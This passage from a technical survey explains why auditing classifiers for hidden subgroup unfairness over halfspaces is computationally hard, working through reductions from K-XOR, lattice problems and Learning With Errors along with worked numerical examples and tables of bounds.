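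These proofs also rule out non-constructive audits over halfspaces, because they show that an efficient algorithm cannot tell data that some halfspace fits almost perfectly from data on which every halfspace does little better than guessing. They do not rule out efficient learners that can output more complicated rules. Such a rule might predict the labels well even where every halfspace fails, so the learner might succeed on both kinds of data without solving the puzzle. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) adds this caveat to the result on conjunctions. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, thinks that proving hardness for all learners from P ≠ NP alone would probably take a dramatic breakthrough.

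### Auditors that may name any group

Hardness results that apply to every efficient learner assume that some cryptographic scheme is secure or that some kind of random problem is hard to solve. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues proved an early one by assuming the security of the Ajtai–Dwork encryption scheme. Their result applies only when the best halfspace is barely better than guessing, so it rules out efficient detection of tiny disparities but not large ones.

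Daniely extended the hardness result to nearly perfect halfspaces, using a puzzle called K-XOR. Each constraint in the puzzle lists K yes/no variables, some of them negated, and requires an odd number of the listed items to be true. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds it. But if the best assignment satisfies only 99 percent of them, then unless the list of constraints is very long, no known efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random list, for which the best assignment satisfies about half. Daniely assumes that no such algorithm exists, which implies that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/d^c, for any constant c. This holds even when every attribute takes only two values and some halfspace has an error below a chosen constant, however small.

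In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2022) reached a similar conclusion from an assumption that cryptographers have studied more. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of the problems assumed to be hard is estimating the length of its shortest nonzero vector. An efficient learner would give an unexpectedly fast quantum algorithm for every lattice, so Tiegel needs only some lattices to be hard, whereas K-XOR has to be hard for random instances.

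Both proofs use products of attributes. Suppose a model accepts everyone whose score z is below −1 or above 1 and rejects everyone in between. No halfspace in z alone matches these decisions, but if z² is added as a second attribute, the halfspace z² > 1 does. Analysts use the same technique when they add interaction terms to a regression. With enough products, a halfspace can express any polynomial rule.

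Tiegel places people in thin parallel layers stacked along a secret direction, and the model accepts every other layer and rejects the rest. A polynomial that changes sign between layers matches these decisions except in some outlying layers, which contain few people. If continuous LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm that doesn't know the direction can distinguish this data from data with no layers and random decisions.

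The table compares the results for d attributes. Ω omits constant factors. In Tiegel's row, c and c′ are any constants with 0 < c < c′ < 1.

| Result | Assumption | Error of the best rule | Accuracy that is hard to reach | Learners covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guruswami and Raghavendra | P ≠ NP | any constant ε (halfspace) | 1/2 + ε | those that output a halfspace |
| Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, main result | P ≠ NP | any constant ε (halfspace) | 1/2 + ε | those that output a halfspace |
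| Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, cryptographic result | Ajtai–Dwork encryption is secure | 1/2 − 1/poly(d) (halfspace) | 1/2 + 1/poly(d) | all |
| Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues | P ≠ NP | any constant ε (conjunction) | 1/2 + ε | those that output a halfspace |
| Daniely | random K-XOR is hard | any constant η (halfspace) | 1/2 + 1/d^c for any constant c | all |
| Tiegel | lattice problems are hard | exp(−Ω(log^(1−c′) d)) (halfspace) | 1/2 + exp(−Ω(log^(1+c) d)) | all |

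In Tiegel's result, the error of the best halfspace tends to zero as d grows. The theorem rules out algorithms that achieve even an advantage over guessing that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in d, if they use fewer than exp(Ω(log^(1+c) d)) examples and steps. This number eventually exceeds every fixed power of d.

### From noisy labels to a hidden disparity

Tiegel's data contain equal numbers of both labels. Read as an audit, they describe a model that accepts exactly half of all people, so a group with unfairness u, or its complement, agrees with the decisions at a rate of 1/2 + 2u. If a halfspace agrees with the decisions except on a fraction δ of people, then 1/2 + 2u = 1 − δ, and therefore

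u = 1/4 − δ/2.

This is close to the maximum of 1/4 when δ is small. By the same identity, if no efficient algorithm can guarantee an accuracy of 1/2 + τ, no efficient auditor can guarantee finding a group with unfairness of τ/2.

For example, with δ = 0.01 and a population of 100,000, half of whom belong to the group, the model accepts 49,500 of the 50,000 members and 500 of the 50,000 others, or 99 percent of the group and 1 percent of everyone else. The group's unfairness is 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, which is 98 percent of the maximum. An auditor with a lower threshold of γ′ = 0.001 could meet its requirement by naming a group that contains half the population and has an acceptance rate of 50.2 percent. Under Tiegel's assumption, no efficient method can guarantee finding even a disparity that small on all data once the number of attributes is large.

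In Tiegel's own construction, the halfspace contains everyone the model accepts and a few people it rejects. With δ = 0.01, this group makes up 51 percent of the population, and the model accepts 98 percent of its members and nobody outside it. The unfairness is again 0.245.

Allowing the auditor to answer only "fair" or "unfair" does not help. Both Daniely and Tiegel show that efficient algorithms cannot tell their hard data from data in which a coin flip decided each label. On the coin-flip data, the auditor must answer "fair" because every group has an unfairness of zero. An efficient non-constructive auditor would therefore tell the two kinds of data apart. Collecting more records does not help either, because the auditor already has enough data but no fast search method.

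One of Daniely's results needs no unproven assumption. It concerns statistical query algorithms, which request population averages, each accurate to within some error, rather than individual records. A regulator that requests acceptance rates for groups of its own choosing works this way. Daniely proved that no such algorithm can guarantee any useful advantage over guessing if it makes polynomially many queries and the permitted error is at least 1 over a polynomial. This holds even when nearly everyone lies clearly on one side of the hidden halfspace's boundary, so borderline cases do not cause the difficulty.

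### Conjunctions and legal categories

Conjunctions are the halfspaces that most resemble the categories in anti-discrimination rules. Kearns and colleagues cite a Facebook hate speech policy, reported by ProPublica in 2017, that protected any group definable by combining attributes such as race, sex, religious affiliation and serious disability. It protected Black women, for example, as a group in their own right.

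Searching only for conjunctions is still hard in the worst case. The result of Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues implies that a conjunction can have an unfairness of 0.245 in a population where finding any conjunction, or even any halfspace, with an unfairness of 0.005 is NP-hard. But a group with an unfairness of 0.245 must contain about half the population, and a conjunction of three independent, evenly split attributes contains only an eighth. The hidden conjunction therefore has to combine many conditions that almost everyone meets, such as having none of fifty uncommon characteristics. Its complement is everyone with at least one of those characteristics, and few laws define a group in this way.

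A legal category usually combines only a few attributes, and an auditor can check all such groups. With 18 yes/no attributes, there are 7,176 conjunctions of one to three conditions, which a computer can go through in moments. For any fixed limit k on the number of conditions, the count grows polynomially, as d^k, where d is the number of attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) predicts that European audits may have to cover several thousand subgroups, and identifies the shortage of data on each one as the main obstacle.

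Longer conjunctions may also define groups too small to reach the auditor's threshold. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, a group defined by five conditions contains 1/32 of the population. For a model that accepts half of all people, the unfairness of such a group is at most 1/32 × 1/2, or about 0.016. An auditor with a threshold of 0.02 therefore needs to check only the 56,136 conjunctions of up to four conditions. The NP-hardness result depends on populations in which long conjunctions still define large groups.

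The NP-hardness result does not cover an auditor who may report any kind of group, but there is other evidence against an efficient method. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues point out that an agnostic learner for conjunctions, whatever form its output takes, could also learn DNF formulas, which are rules that accept anyone who meets at least one of several conjunctions. Learning DNF formulas efficiently is a major open problem. Suppose a model accepts half of all people by a rule with s conjunctions. At least one of these covers at least 1/(2s) of the population, and the model accepts everyone it covers, so the model's unfairness is at least 1/(2s) × 1/2 = 1/(4s). An auditor that could always detect a disparity of this size would predict the model's decisions better than guessing, and boosting could then reproduce the model almost exactly. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz have shown that learning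 DNF formulas is hard if random instances of K-SAT are hard to refute. This argument concerns small disparities when s is large, and does not show that a nearly maximal disparity can go undetected.

The fastest known algorithm for agnostically learning conjunctions on arbitrary data, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, takes time 2 to the power of about d^(1/3), where d is the number of attributes, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The previous best exponent was about d^(1/2). Doubling the exponent now takes eight times as many attributes, up from four times, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

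### Hard distributions and ordinary data

These worst-case theorems show that for every efficient auditor, there is some distribution on which it fails. They do not imply that any particular data set is hard to audit, and heuristics often find disparities in real data.

If the model accepted 100 percent of the group and 0 percent of everyone else, linear programming would efficiently find a matching halfspace. Tiegel notes that the problem stays easy as long as the best halfspace's error is at most of order (log d)/d. At that error rate, there is roughly a 1/d chance that the halfspace misclassifies nobody in a random sample of d people, so an auditor that keeps drawing samples soon gets such a sample. For d = 1,000, (log d)/d is about 0.7 percent. But acceptance rates of 99 percent in the group and 1 percent outside it can be hard to detect when there are many attributes.

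How hard the halfspace is to find depends on where the exceptions fall as well as how many there are. If the model followed a halfspace but reversed 1 percent of its decisions at random, known algorithms would find the halfspace efficiently. In Tiegel's data, the exceptions form a pattern, and a person's attributes fully determine the decision, so the difficulty does not come from randomness in the model or from attributes that the auditor cannot see.

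The theorems also describe behavior as the number of attributes grows, and do not give a threshold for a data set with 18 attributes. If c′ is 1/2 and the hidden constants in Tiegel's bounds are 1, the best halfspace's error does not fall to 1 percent until there are about 1.6 billion attributes, including all the products. With a smaller c′, the error reaches 1 percent with fewer attributes, but the lower bound on running time is weaker because c must be smaller than c′.

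*Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) identifies conditions under which yes/no data become tractable. It compares the learner's accuracy with that of the best halfspace when each attribute is flipped independently with a small probability σ. If a halfspace still agrees with 90 percent of a balanced model's decisions after 1 percent of the attributes are flipped, the paper's algorithm finds a rule with nearly 90 percent accuracy, and therefore a group with unfairness of nearly 0.2. The group need not be a halfspace, because the algorithm fits a polynomial to the decisions.

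They also require that weighted sums of the attributes rarely stray far from their averages. The running time is then polynomial in d for any fixed σ and ε, but the power of d grows as σ or ε shrinks and may be too large for practical use. If Daniely's assumption is correct, his hard populations must violate at least one of these conditions, so either small changes to people's attributes destroy the hidden group's link to the decisions or some weighted sums take extreme values too often.

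## Gaussian data: how the hardness proof works

The worst-case theorems rely on artificial populations. Several learning problems that are hard on arbitrary data have efficient solutions on Gaussian data, where the attributes are independent and follow bell curves. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) proved that finding a nearly optimal halfspace remains hard on Gaussian data, provided that a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE) is hard. Hsu and colleagues adapted the proof to audits in 2024, and Huang and Juba extended it to homogeneous halfspaces in 2026.

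All three proofs construct a model whose decisions look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm but treat some halfspace unfairly. An efficient auditor would detect this unfairness and could therefore be used to solve LWE. The hidden disparity is much smaller than in the worst-case theorems, typically a few percentage points in acceptance rate.

### Learning With Errors

In the learning with errors (LWE) problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, a solver tries to find d secret whole numbers from approximate linear equations. The arithmetic is modulo a number q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. Suppose q is 11 and the secret is (3, 7). An equation with coefficients 2 and 5 has the value 2×3 + 5×7 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 8. The solver sees the coefficients and an answer with a small random error, perhaps 9 instead of 8. The coefficients are uniformly random,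 and the solver can have many equations.

Without the errors, Gaussian elimination finds the secret from about d equations. It multiplies equations by constants and subtracts them from one another until a single unknown remains. With errors, the same steps also multiply and add the errors, which soon cover the whole range from 0 to q − 1, so the last equation contains no information about the secret. Trying every possible secret to find the one that makes all the answers nearly right would take too long, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰ secrets when q = 101 and d = 100.

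The hardness proofs use a version of the problem that looks easier. The solver only has to tell whether it has received noisy equations of this kind or the same random coefficients with answers chosen uniformly at random. If this version is hard, then finding the secret is hard too. The proofs assume that no algorithm running in time 2 to the power of d^β, for any constant β below 1, can do noticeably better than guessing when q is at most a fixed power of d and the errors are typically of order √d. Much of modern encryption rests on similar assumptions.

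### Continuous LWE

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. The coefficients become a standard Gaussian vector x, and the secret becomes a direction s, a list of d weights whose squares sum to 1. The weighted sum s·x = s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d is then a standard Gaussian number, which can be thought of as a person's score. The solver sees x and

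y = (s·x + z) mod T,

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and "mod T" means the remainder after subtracting as many whole multiples of T as possible. With T = 0.3 and no noise, a score of 1.00 leaves a remainder of 0.10, and so do scores of 0.40 and −0.20. The remainder gives the position of a score within its period of length T, but not which period it is in. As before, the solver must distinguish such data from random data, in which y is uniform between 0 and T and has nothing to do with x.

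Bruna and colleagues related this problem directly to lattice problems through a quantum algorithm. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, found a simpler route, which converts LWE equations into continuous LWE samples one at a time. Measured in units of q, the coefficients and answers start out as fractions between 0 and 1. The conversion has four steps:

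- Add a little Gaussian noise to each answer, so that the errors are no longer restricted to a grid.
- Add a little Gaussian noise to each coefficient, so that the coefficients fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly.
- Replace each coefficient with a random Gaussian number that has the same fractional part. A coefficient of 0.3 might become −0.7, 1.3 or 2.3, with probabilities that follow a bell curve.
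- Rescale the secret to length 1, and rotate it at random together with the coefficients.

The third step works because the secret consists of whole numbers. If one of them is 3, its term in the equation is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 before the replacement and might be 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 afterwards, which has the same fractional part, so the answer remains correct. The conversion doesn't change the number of equations or dimensions, and uniformly random answers stay uniformly random. An efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would therefore solve LWE.

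Rescaling a long secret to length 1 shortens the period T to about 1 divided by the original length, up to logarithmic factors. This matters for audits because the hidden disparity is proportional to T. When each attribute has variance 1, the theorem of Bruna and colleagues covers periods up to about 1.25/√d, which is 0.295 for 18 attributes and 0.04 for 1,000. The theorem is asymptotic in d, however, so it proves nothing about 18 attributes in particular.

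To obtain longer periods, Gupte and colleagues used sparse secrets, in which k entries are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Such a secret has length √k, however large d is. They proved that LWE with sparse secrets is as hard as ordinary LWE in some smaller number of dimensions ℓ, with errors larger by a factor of order √k, as long as there are far more sparse secrets than the q^ℓ secrets of the smaller problem. Their bound on T also depended on the number of samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed that dependence and arrived at

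T = 1/(C√(k log d)),

where C is a constant and k can be anything from a fixed power of log d, however small, to a small constant fraction of d.

Without the final rotation, the secret direction stays sparse, and Gupte and colleagues show that continuous LWE is hard in this case too. The unfairly treated group can therefore be simple to describe. It might be everyone with a positive total on a scorecard that adds k₁ attributes, subtracts k₂ others and ignores the rest. The hard part for the auditor is finding which attributes the scorecard uses.

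### From remainders to decisions

Diakonikolas and colleagues turn a continuous LWE sample into an audit record by keeping x and replacing the remainder y with a label, which is "accept" if y is at most T/2 and "reject" otherwise. If the data contain a secret direction s, the records describe a model that accepts and rejects people in alternating bands of width T/2 along s. With T = 0.3 and no noise, a lender using this model accepts scores from 0 to 0.15, rejects scores from 0.15 to 0.30, accepts scores from 0.30 to 0.45, and so on. The bands continue below zero, where the lender rejects scores in the first band and accepts those in the next.

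If the data are random, y falls in the lower half of its range with probability 1/2, whatever x is. The records then describe a model that decides by coin flip, so every halfspace has exactly zero unfairness.

Simple summary statistics do not distinguish the two models. The attributes are standard Gaussian in both cases, and both models accept exactly half of all people. The banded model does so because changing the sign of s·x + z turns every acceptance into a rejection, and positive and negative values are equally likely. For the same reason, the attributes have the same variances and correlations among accepted people as among rejected people.

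Suppose an efficient auditor exists. The proofs below show that the banded model always treats some halfspace with an unfairness proportional to T. To solve continuous LWE, one converts the samples into audit records, gives them to the auditor, and uses fresh records to measure the disparity of the group the auditor returns. If the disparity is clearly above zero, the data contain a secret direction.

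For example, with T = 0.3 the worst unfairness is at least 0.015, so an auditor that guarantees half of the worst unfairness must return a group whose unfairness is at least 0.0075. On 10,000 fresh records, the standard error of the measured unfairness is at most 0.0025, so the group's unfairness is at least three standard errors above zero. On coin-flip data, a group could reach that level only by chance. Every step other than the audit is fast, so an efficient auditor would give an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE, and therefore for LWE. A non-constructive auditor would also suffice, as in the worst-case proofs.

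Auditing remains hard even if the auditor may return groups that are not halfspaces. The set of people the banded model accepts is one such group, and it has the maximum unfairness of 1/4. But an efficient auditor that could find this set, or any other group with a noticeable disparity, would also distinguish the banded model from the coin flips.

### Noise and features the auditor cannot see

Continuous LWE is easy without noise. Bruna and colleagues solve it with the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in a lattice. From d + 1 samples, LLL finds a combination of the vectors x, with whole-number coefficients, that is nearly zero. The same combination of the scores is then so close to zero that the solver can recover it from the remainders with no unknown multiple of T, which gives an exact linear equation in s. After collecting d such equations, the solver finds s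 with ordinary algebra. The coefficients can be enormous, so they would magnify even slight noise in the remainders enough to make the equations useless.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) shows the same boundary for models that output a periodic function of a score. If the noise is as small as 1 over a polynomial in d, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the model, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. If the noise is exponentially small, an algorithm based on LLL can learn some of these models.

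In an audit, features that the auditor cannot see can take the place of z. Suppose a lender adds 0.01 × x′ to the score s·x, where x′ is a standardised Gaussian feature that is hidden from the auditor and unrelated to the protected attributes. The lender's rule is deterministic, but to an auditor who sees only x, the score appears to include Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. When T = 0.3, about 5 percent of decisions differ from those based on s·x alone.

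The noise can also be far smaller than the bands. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that continuous LWE remains hard when σ is 1/k^κ, for any constant κ. If k grows as a fixed power of d, a large enough κ makes the noise unlikely to change any decision in a polynomial-sized sample. An efficient auditor that succeeded without noise would then succeed with it, so noiseless banded decisions are also hard to audit. This does not conflict with the LLL attack, because that attack needs exact remainders and a yes/no decision reveals only which half of its period a score falls in.

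### Two opposed halfspaces

It remains to show that the banded model treats some halfspace unfairly. Hsu and colleagues use an argument that Diakonikolas and colleagues had devised for learning. They consider two halfspaces that face each other along s:

- h₁ contains everyone with s·x above T/6.
- h₂ contains everyone with s·x below T/3.

Everyone belongs to at least one of these groups. The people who belong to both have scores between T/6 and T/3, a strip B in the middle of an accepted band. If one counts each person's memberships, the total is therefore 1 for people outside B and 2 for people inside it. Covariances add up in the same way, and a constant has no covariance with anything, so

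Cov(h₁, A) + Cov(h₂, A) = Cov(B, A) = Pr(B) × (Pr(accept | B) − 1/2),

where A is 1 for accepted people and 0 for the rest.

The strip has width T/6 and lies near the peak of the bell curve, where the density is about 0.399, so it contains about 0.066T of the population. Nearly everyone in it is accepted, because the noise would have to exceed T/6 to push a score out of the band. With T = 0.3 and σ = 0.01, T/6 is five standard deviations, and noise that large occurs less than once in a million cases. The two covariances therefore sum to about 0.033T, so at least one of the halfspaces has unfairness of T/60 or more.

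With T = 0.3 and no noise, h₁ has an unfairness of 0.0050 and h₂ has 0.0049. The proof uses only the middle third of an accepted band, leaving a margin of T/6 on each side. Using the whole band would triple the bound, but noise flips many decisions near the edges, and the margin keeps the calculation simple.

This argument cannot work with homogeneous halfspaces. If both thresholds are zero, the opposed halfspaces do not overlap, and their covariances always cancel. Moving one threshold away from zero creates an overlap, but the argument then shows only that one of the two groups is treated unfairly, and that group may be the one with the non-zero threshold. The 2024 theorem therefore left open whether the same hardness result holds for an auditor restricted to homogeneous halfspaces.

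### The halfspace with threshold zero

Huang and Juba answered this by calculating the unfairness of the group s·x > 0 itself. Let f(v) be 1 if the model accepts a score of v and −1 if it rejects it. Without noise, f is a square wave, which jumps between 1 and −1 every T/2. The group contains half the population and the model accepts half of all people, so

u(s) = Pr(accept and s·x > 0) − 1/4 = ½ ∫₀^∞ f(v) φ(v) dv,

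where φ is the density of the bell curve.

A square wave is a sum of sine waves, known as its Fourier series. With ω = 2π/T,

f(v) = (4/π) × [sin(ωv) + sin(3ωv)/3 + sin(5ωv)/5 + …].

Each sine wave can then be integrated separately. Integration by parts gives

∫₀^∞ sin(ωt) φ(t) dt = φ(0)/ω + (1/ω) ∫₀^∞ cos(ωt) φ′(t) dt.

The last term is smaller than the first by a factor of about ω², so the integral is close to φ(0)/ω, or 0.399/ω. The integral is positive for every ω because the bell curve falls as t increases, so each positive half of the wave adds more than the next negative half subtracts.

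The other waves have frequencies 3ω, 5ω and so on, and their integrals are smaller in proportion. Dividing by 3, 5 and so on a second time, as the series requires, gives contributions in the ratio 1 : 1/9 : 1/25. These sum to π²/8, so

u(s) ≈ ½ × (4/π) × (0.399/ω) × (π²/8) = 0.399 × T/8 ≈ T/20.

Noise multiplies the contribution at frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2), so it shrinks the higher frequencies faster. Since every contribution is positive, the first alone gives a lower bound on the unfairness of about 0.04T × exp(−2π²σ²/T²). With T = 0.3, noise of σ = 0.01 lowers the unfairness from 0.0150 to 0.0134, and noise of σ = 0.03 lowers it to 0.0102. At σ = 0.3, a whole period, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The hardness of continuous LWE allows σ to be much smaller than T, so the unfairness remains proportional to T.

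Huang and Juba state a slightly weaker bound, with 0.025 in place of 0.04, for thresholds at every multiple of T. In their appendix, they get a lower bound by replacing one factor of an integrand with a smaller one. This step is not valid as written, because the sine multiplying that factor changes sign. The result on audits requires only the zero threshold, and the direct calculation for that threshold avoids this step.

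### An example with narrow bands

The table shows how the lender with T = 0.3 and no noise treats the group s·x > 0. Each row covers one period, which consists of an accepted band and the rejected band just above it. The figures are percentages of the whole population.

| Score s·x | Accepted | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 5.96 | 5.83 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 5.57 | 5.21 | 0.36 |
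| 0.6 to 0.9 | 4.76 | 4.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 2.66 | 2.17 | 0.49 |
| Above 1.5 | 3.82 | 2.86 | 0.97 |
| Whole group | 26.5 | 23.5 | 3.0 |

In every period, the accepted band is nearer the peak of the bell curve than the rejected band, so it contains slightly more people. The group makes up 50 percent of the population. The lender accepts 53 percent of its members (26.5 percent of the population) and 47 percent of everyone else. The unfairness is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, which matches the formula T/20.

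Someone who knows s can confirm this disparity with about 2,500 decisions by checking how often acceptance coincides with a positive score. The expected rate is 53 percent, which is about three standard errors above 50 percent because the standard error is one percentage point. Someone who also knows T can predict every decision, and the chance of getting twenty in a row right by luck is less than one in a million.

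The disparity depends on where the group's boundary falls. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.075, the middle of the first accepted band, removes only 3 percent of the population from the group but reduces the unfairness to about 0.00004. At 0.15, the edge of the band, the disparity is nearly as large as at 0 but has the opposite sign.

An error in the direction is worse. If the auditor tests a homogeneous halfspace whose direction is at an angle θ to s, people with the same score in the auditor's direction have scores along s that vary with a standard deviation of sin θ, which blurs the bands. Apart from a small correction, the first sine wave's contribution shrinks by a factor of exp(−ω² sin²θ/2), as if the model had noise of size sin θ.

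| Angle from s | Unfairness | Decisions needed for three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.0150 | 2,500 |
| 1° | 0.0122 | 3,800 |
| 5° | 0.0023 | 106,000 |
| 10° | 0.000017 | 2 billion |

At ten degrees from s, about a thousandth of the signal remains. In 18 dimensions, only about one direction in 40 trillion is within ten degrees of s or its opposite, so random guessing is impractical. Starting from a random direction and making small improvements works no better, because the disparity is practically zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move. An auditor who could submit invented applicants could look for the bands by gradually varying one applicant's attributes, but a random sample contains no such sequence.

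### Why linear regression finds nothing

Hsu and colleagues point out that several experiments on subgroup fairness, including those of Kearns and colleagues, used linear regression in place of an exact auditor, even though regression isn't guaranteed to find the worst halfspace. Regression fits a weighted sum of the attributes to the decisions and uses the weights to define a group. It works if the acceptance rate tends to rise or fall as some weighted sum of the attributes increases.

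The banded model has almost no such tendency. The correlation between the score s·x and the decision is

(4/π) × ω × exp(−ω²/2) = (8/T) × exp(−2π²/T²).

For T = 0.3, ω is 20.94 and the correlation is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Detecting it would take around 10¹⁸⁸ decisions. Every direction at right angles to s has a correlation of exactly zero, so there is no other signal for regression to detect.

The group s·x > 0 has a visible disparity because its boundary is sharp and coincides with the edge of a band. It includes people just above zero but not those just below, so the acceptances and rejections on one side cannot cancel those on the other. A linear score instead rises steadily through each band, and the smooth bell curve makes the contributions of neighbouring bands cancel almost perfectly.

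With 45,000 records and 18 attributes, regression would still return weights, but they would reflect sampling error and point in a random direction. The resulting halfspace would show an unfairness of about 0.004 on the records used to fit it and essentially none on new records. An auditor who checked it on new records would correctly discard it, but might then wrongly conclude that the model is fair to every halfspace.

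Adding interaction terms helps very little. Squares and products of two attributes have no correlation with the decisions, because the pattern reverses when the score changes sign. Products of three attributes raise the best available correlation only to about 3 × 10⁻⁹². Bruna and colleagues analyse a similar test on a version of continuous LWE in which everyone's remainder is close to zero. In that version, the variance along s differs so little from the variance in other directions that their test takes time exponential in 1/T².

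Regression works when the bands are wide. With T = 2, the correlation is 0.029, and about 11,000 decisions are enough to detect it along a known direction. With T = 1, the correlation is only 2 × 10⁻⁸. As T decreases from 1 to 0.3, the unfairness of the group s·x > 0 falls only about threefold, while the correlation that regression relies on falls by a factor of more than 10⁸⁵.

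## Which additive and multiplicative guarantees are ruled out

If LWE is hard, every efficient auditor, whether or not it uses linear regression, fails on some banded model, and the width of the bands determines which guarantees the auditor cannot meet. Hsu and colleagues worked out which guarantees are ruled out for general halfspaces, and Huang and Juba did the same for homogeneous ones. Their theorems assume standard Gaussian attributes and place no restrictions on the model.

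### Two cases that no efficient algorithm can tell apart

Both papers derive their bounds from a single theorem. It uses the number k of non-zero entries in the sparse secret, which can be anything from a fixed power of log d, however small, to a small constant fraction of d. An algorithm receives records from one of two models:

- Under the unfair model, some halfspace has an unfairness u₀ of order 1/√(k log d).
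- Under the fair model, every halfspace has an unfairness of exactly zero.

For any constant β below 1, no algorithm running in time d^(O(k^β)) can tell the fair model from the unfair one with an advantage of d^(−O(k^β)). The advantage is the probability that the algorithm answers "unfair" for the unfair model minus the probability that it does so for the fair one, so guessing gives an advantage of zero.

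### Additive error

An auditor that guarantees an additive error ε of at most u₀/2 must name a group with unfairness of at least u₀/2 when given the unfair model. Any group it names has zero unfairness if the model is fair. A fresh sample on the order of 1/u₀² records is enough to tell the two cases apart, so the auditor must take longer than d^(k^β).

Since ε is of order 1/√(k log d), k is of order 1/(ε² log d). Substituting this into the running time gives the bound as a function of the error. Ignoring constants in the exponent, an auditor with additive error ε needs more time than

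d^((1/(ε² log d))^β)

for every constant β below 1. The bound holds for any ε between about 1/√(d log d) and 1/log^(1/2+c) d, where c is any constant above zero. At the upper end, k is log^(2c) d, so the power of d keeps growing and the running time eventually exceeds every polynomial. No polynomial-time auditor can therefore achieve an additive error of 1/log^(1/2+c) d. Smaller errors are at least as hard, because an auditor that achieves one also achieves the larger error.

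| Additive error ε | Running time that is too short, for every β < 1 |
|---|---|
| 1/log^(1/2+c) d | d^(log^(2cβ) d) |
| 1/log d | d^(log^β d) |
| 1/d^(1/4) | d^((√d / log d)^β) |
| 1/√(d log d) | d^(d^β) |

The last row is close to exponential time. The first two are only slightly above polynomial time, but they concern much larger errors.

The theorem does not cover errors larger than about 1/√(log d), because k would have to be less than 1. According to Huang and Juba, the best known learners for homogeneous halfspaces achieve a constant error in polynomial time and an error of order 1/√(log d) in quasi-polynomial time (d raised to a power of log d). For errors in between, such as 1/log^0.4 d, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that none exists.

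### Multiplicative factors

No polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding even a 1/poly(d) fraction of the worst unfairness, opt. This rules out guarantees of opt/10, opt/d, and opt/d¹⁰.

The proof again uses the auditor to tell the two models apart. Given the unfair model, an auditor that guarantees a fraction α of opt returns a group with unfairness at least αu₀, which is still at least 1 over a polynomial in d. If u₀ is 0.015, d is 1,000 and α is 1/d, the group's unfairness may be only 0.000015. Confirming it to three standard errors takes 2.5 billion fresh records, which is impractical but still polynomial in d. Together, the auditor and this check would solve LWE in less time than the assumption allows.

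Huang and Juba point out that no comparable multiplicative bound is known for learning halfspaces. The approximation factor in learning multiplies the error, and when the hidden disparity is small, a coin flip's error is already close to the lowest possible. In auditing, the factor multiplies the advantage over guessing, which is zero for a coin flip.

The multiplicative theorem excludes such tiny fractions only because opt tends to zero as d grows in the hard cases. It does not exclude an auditor that finds at least half of the worst unfairness whenever opt is at least 0.1. An additive error of 0.05 is enough for that, since opt − 0.05 is at least half of opt when opt ≥ 0.1.

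The definition of an audit has an upper threshold γ and a lower threshold γ′. If γ shrinks as fast as 1/log^(1/2+c) d, no efficient auditor exists, even if γ′ is as small as 1 over a polynomial. If γ is fixed at 0.1 and γ′ at 0.05, the theorems do not rule out an efficient auditor.

### Audits that need not name a group

A correct verdict of "fair" or "unfair" is enough to tell the two models apart, so a non-constructive auditor that is right 95 percent of the time about each model distinguishes them with advantage 0.9. Hsu and colleagues therefore obtain the same additive and multiplicative bounds for non-constructive audits over general halfspaces.

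No efficient algorithm can always estimate opt, the model's worst unfairness, to within u₀/3, even without identifying the group responsible. Such an estimate would be at most u₀/3 for the fair model and at least 2u₀/3 for the unfair one, so the algorithm could tell the two models apart.

### General and homogeneous halfspaces

Hardness for a large class of groups does not automatically imply hardness for a smaller one, so Huang and Juba needed a new proof to extend the 2024 additive and multiplicative bounds to homogeneous halfspaces. Their unfair and fair models also satisfy the theorem for general halfspaces, because every homogeneous halfspace is a halfspace and a coin flip is fair to every group. The same argument as before extends the bound on non-constructive audits to homogeneous halfspaces.

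The extension also shows that auditing remains hard even when all the groups are large and unfairness is not weighted by group size. Every homogeneous halfspace contains half the population, so its unfairness is half the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Ranking these groups by the unweighted gap would therefore give the same order, and the same bounds would apply, apart from a factor of two.

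### How large a hidden disparity can be

For narrow bands of period T, the worst unfairness is about T/20 or slightly more. With a sparse secret, T is 1/(C√(k log d)), where C is a constant that the theorems do not specify. The middle column below uses C = k = 1 and natural logarithms. The true figures are lower by an unknown factor because C has to be large and k has to grow with d. The last column uses T = 1.25/√d, which does not require a sparse secret.

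| Attributes d | Hidden unfairness, sparse secret | Hidden unfairness, ordinary secret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 0.013 | 0.00006 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0095 | 0.00000006 |

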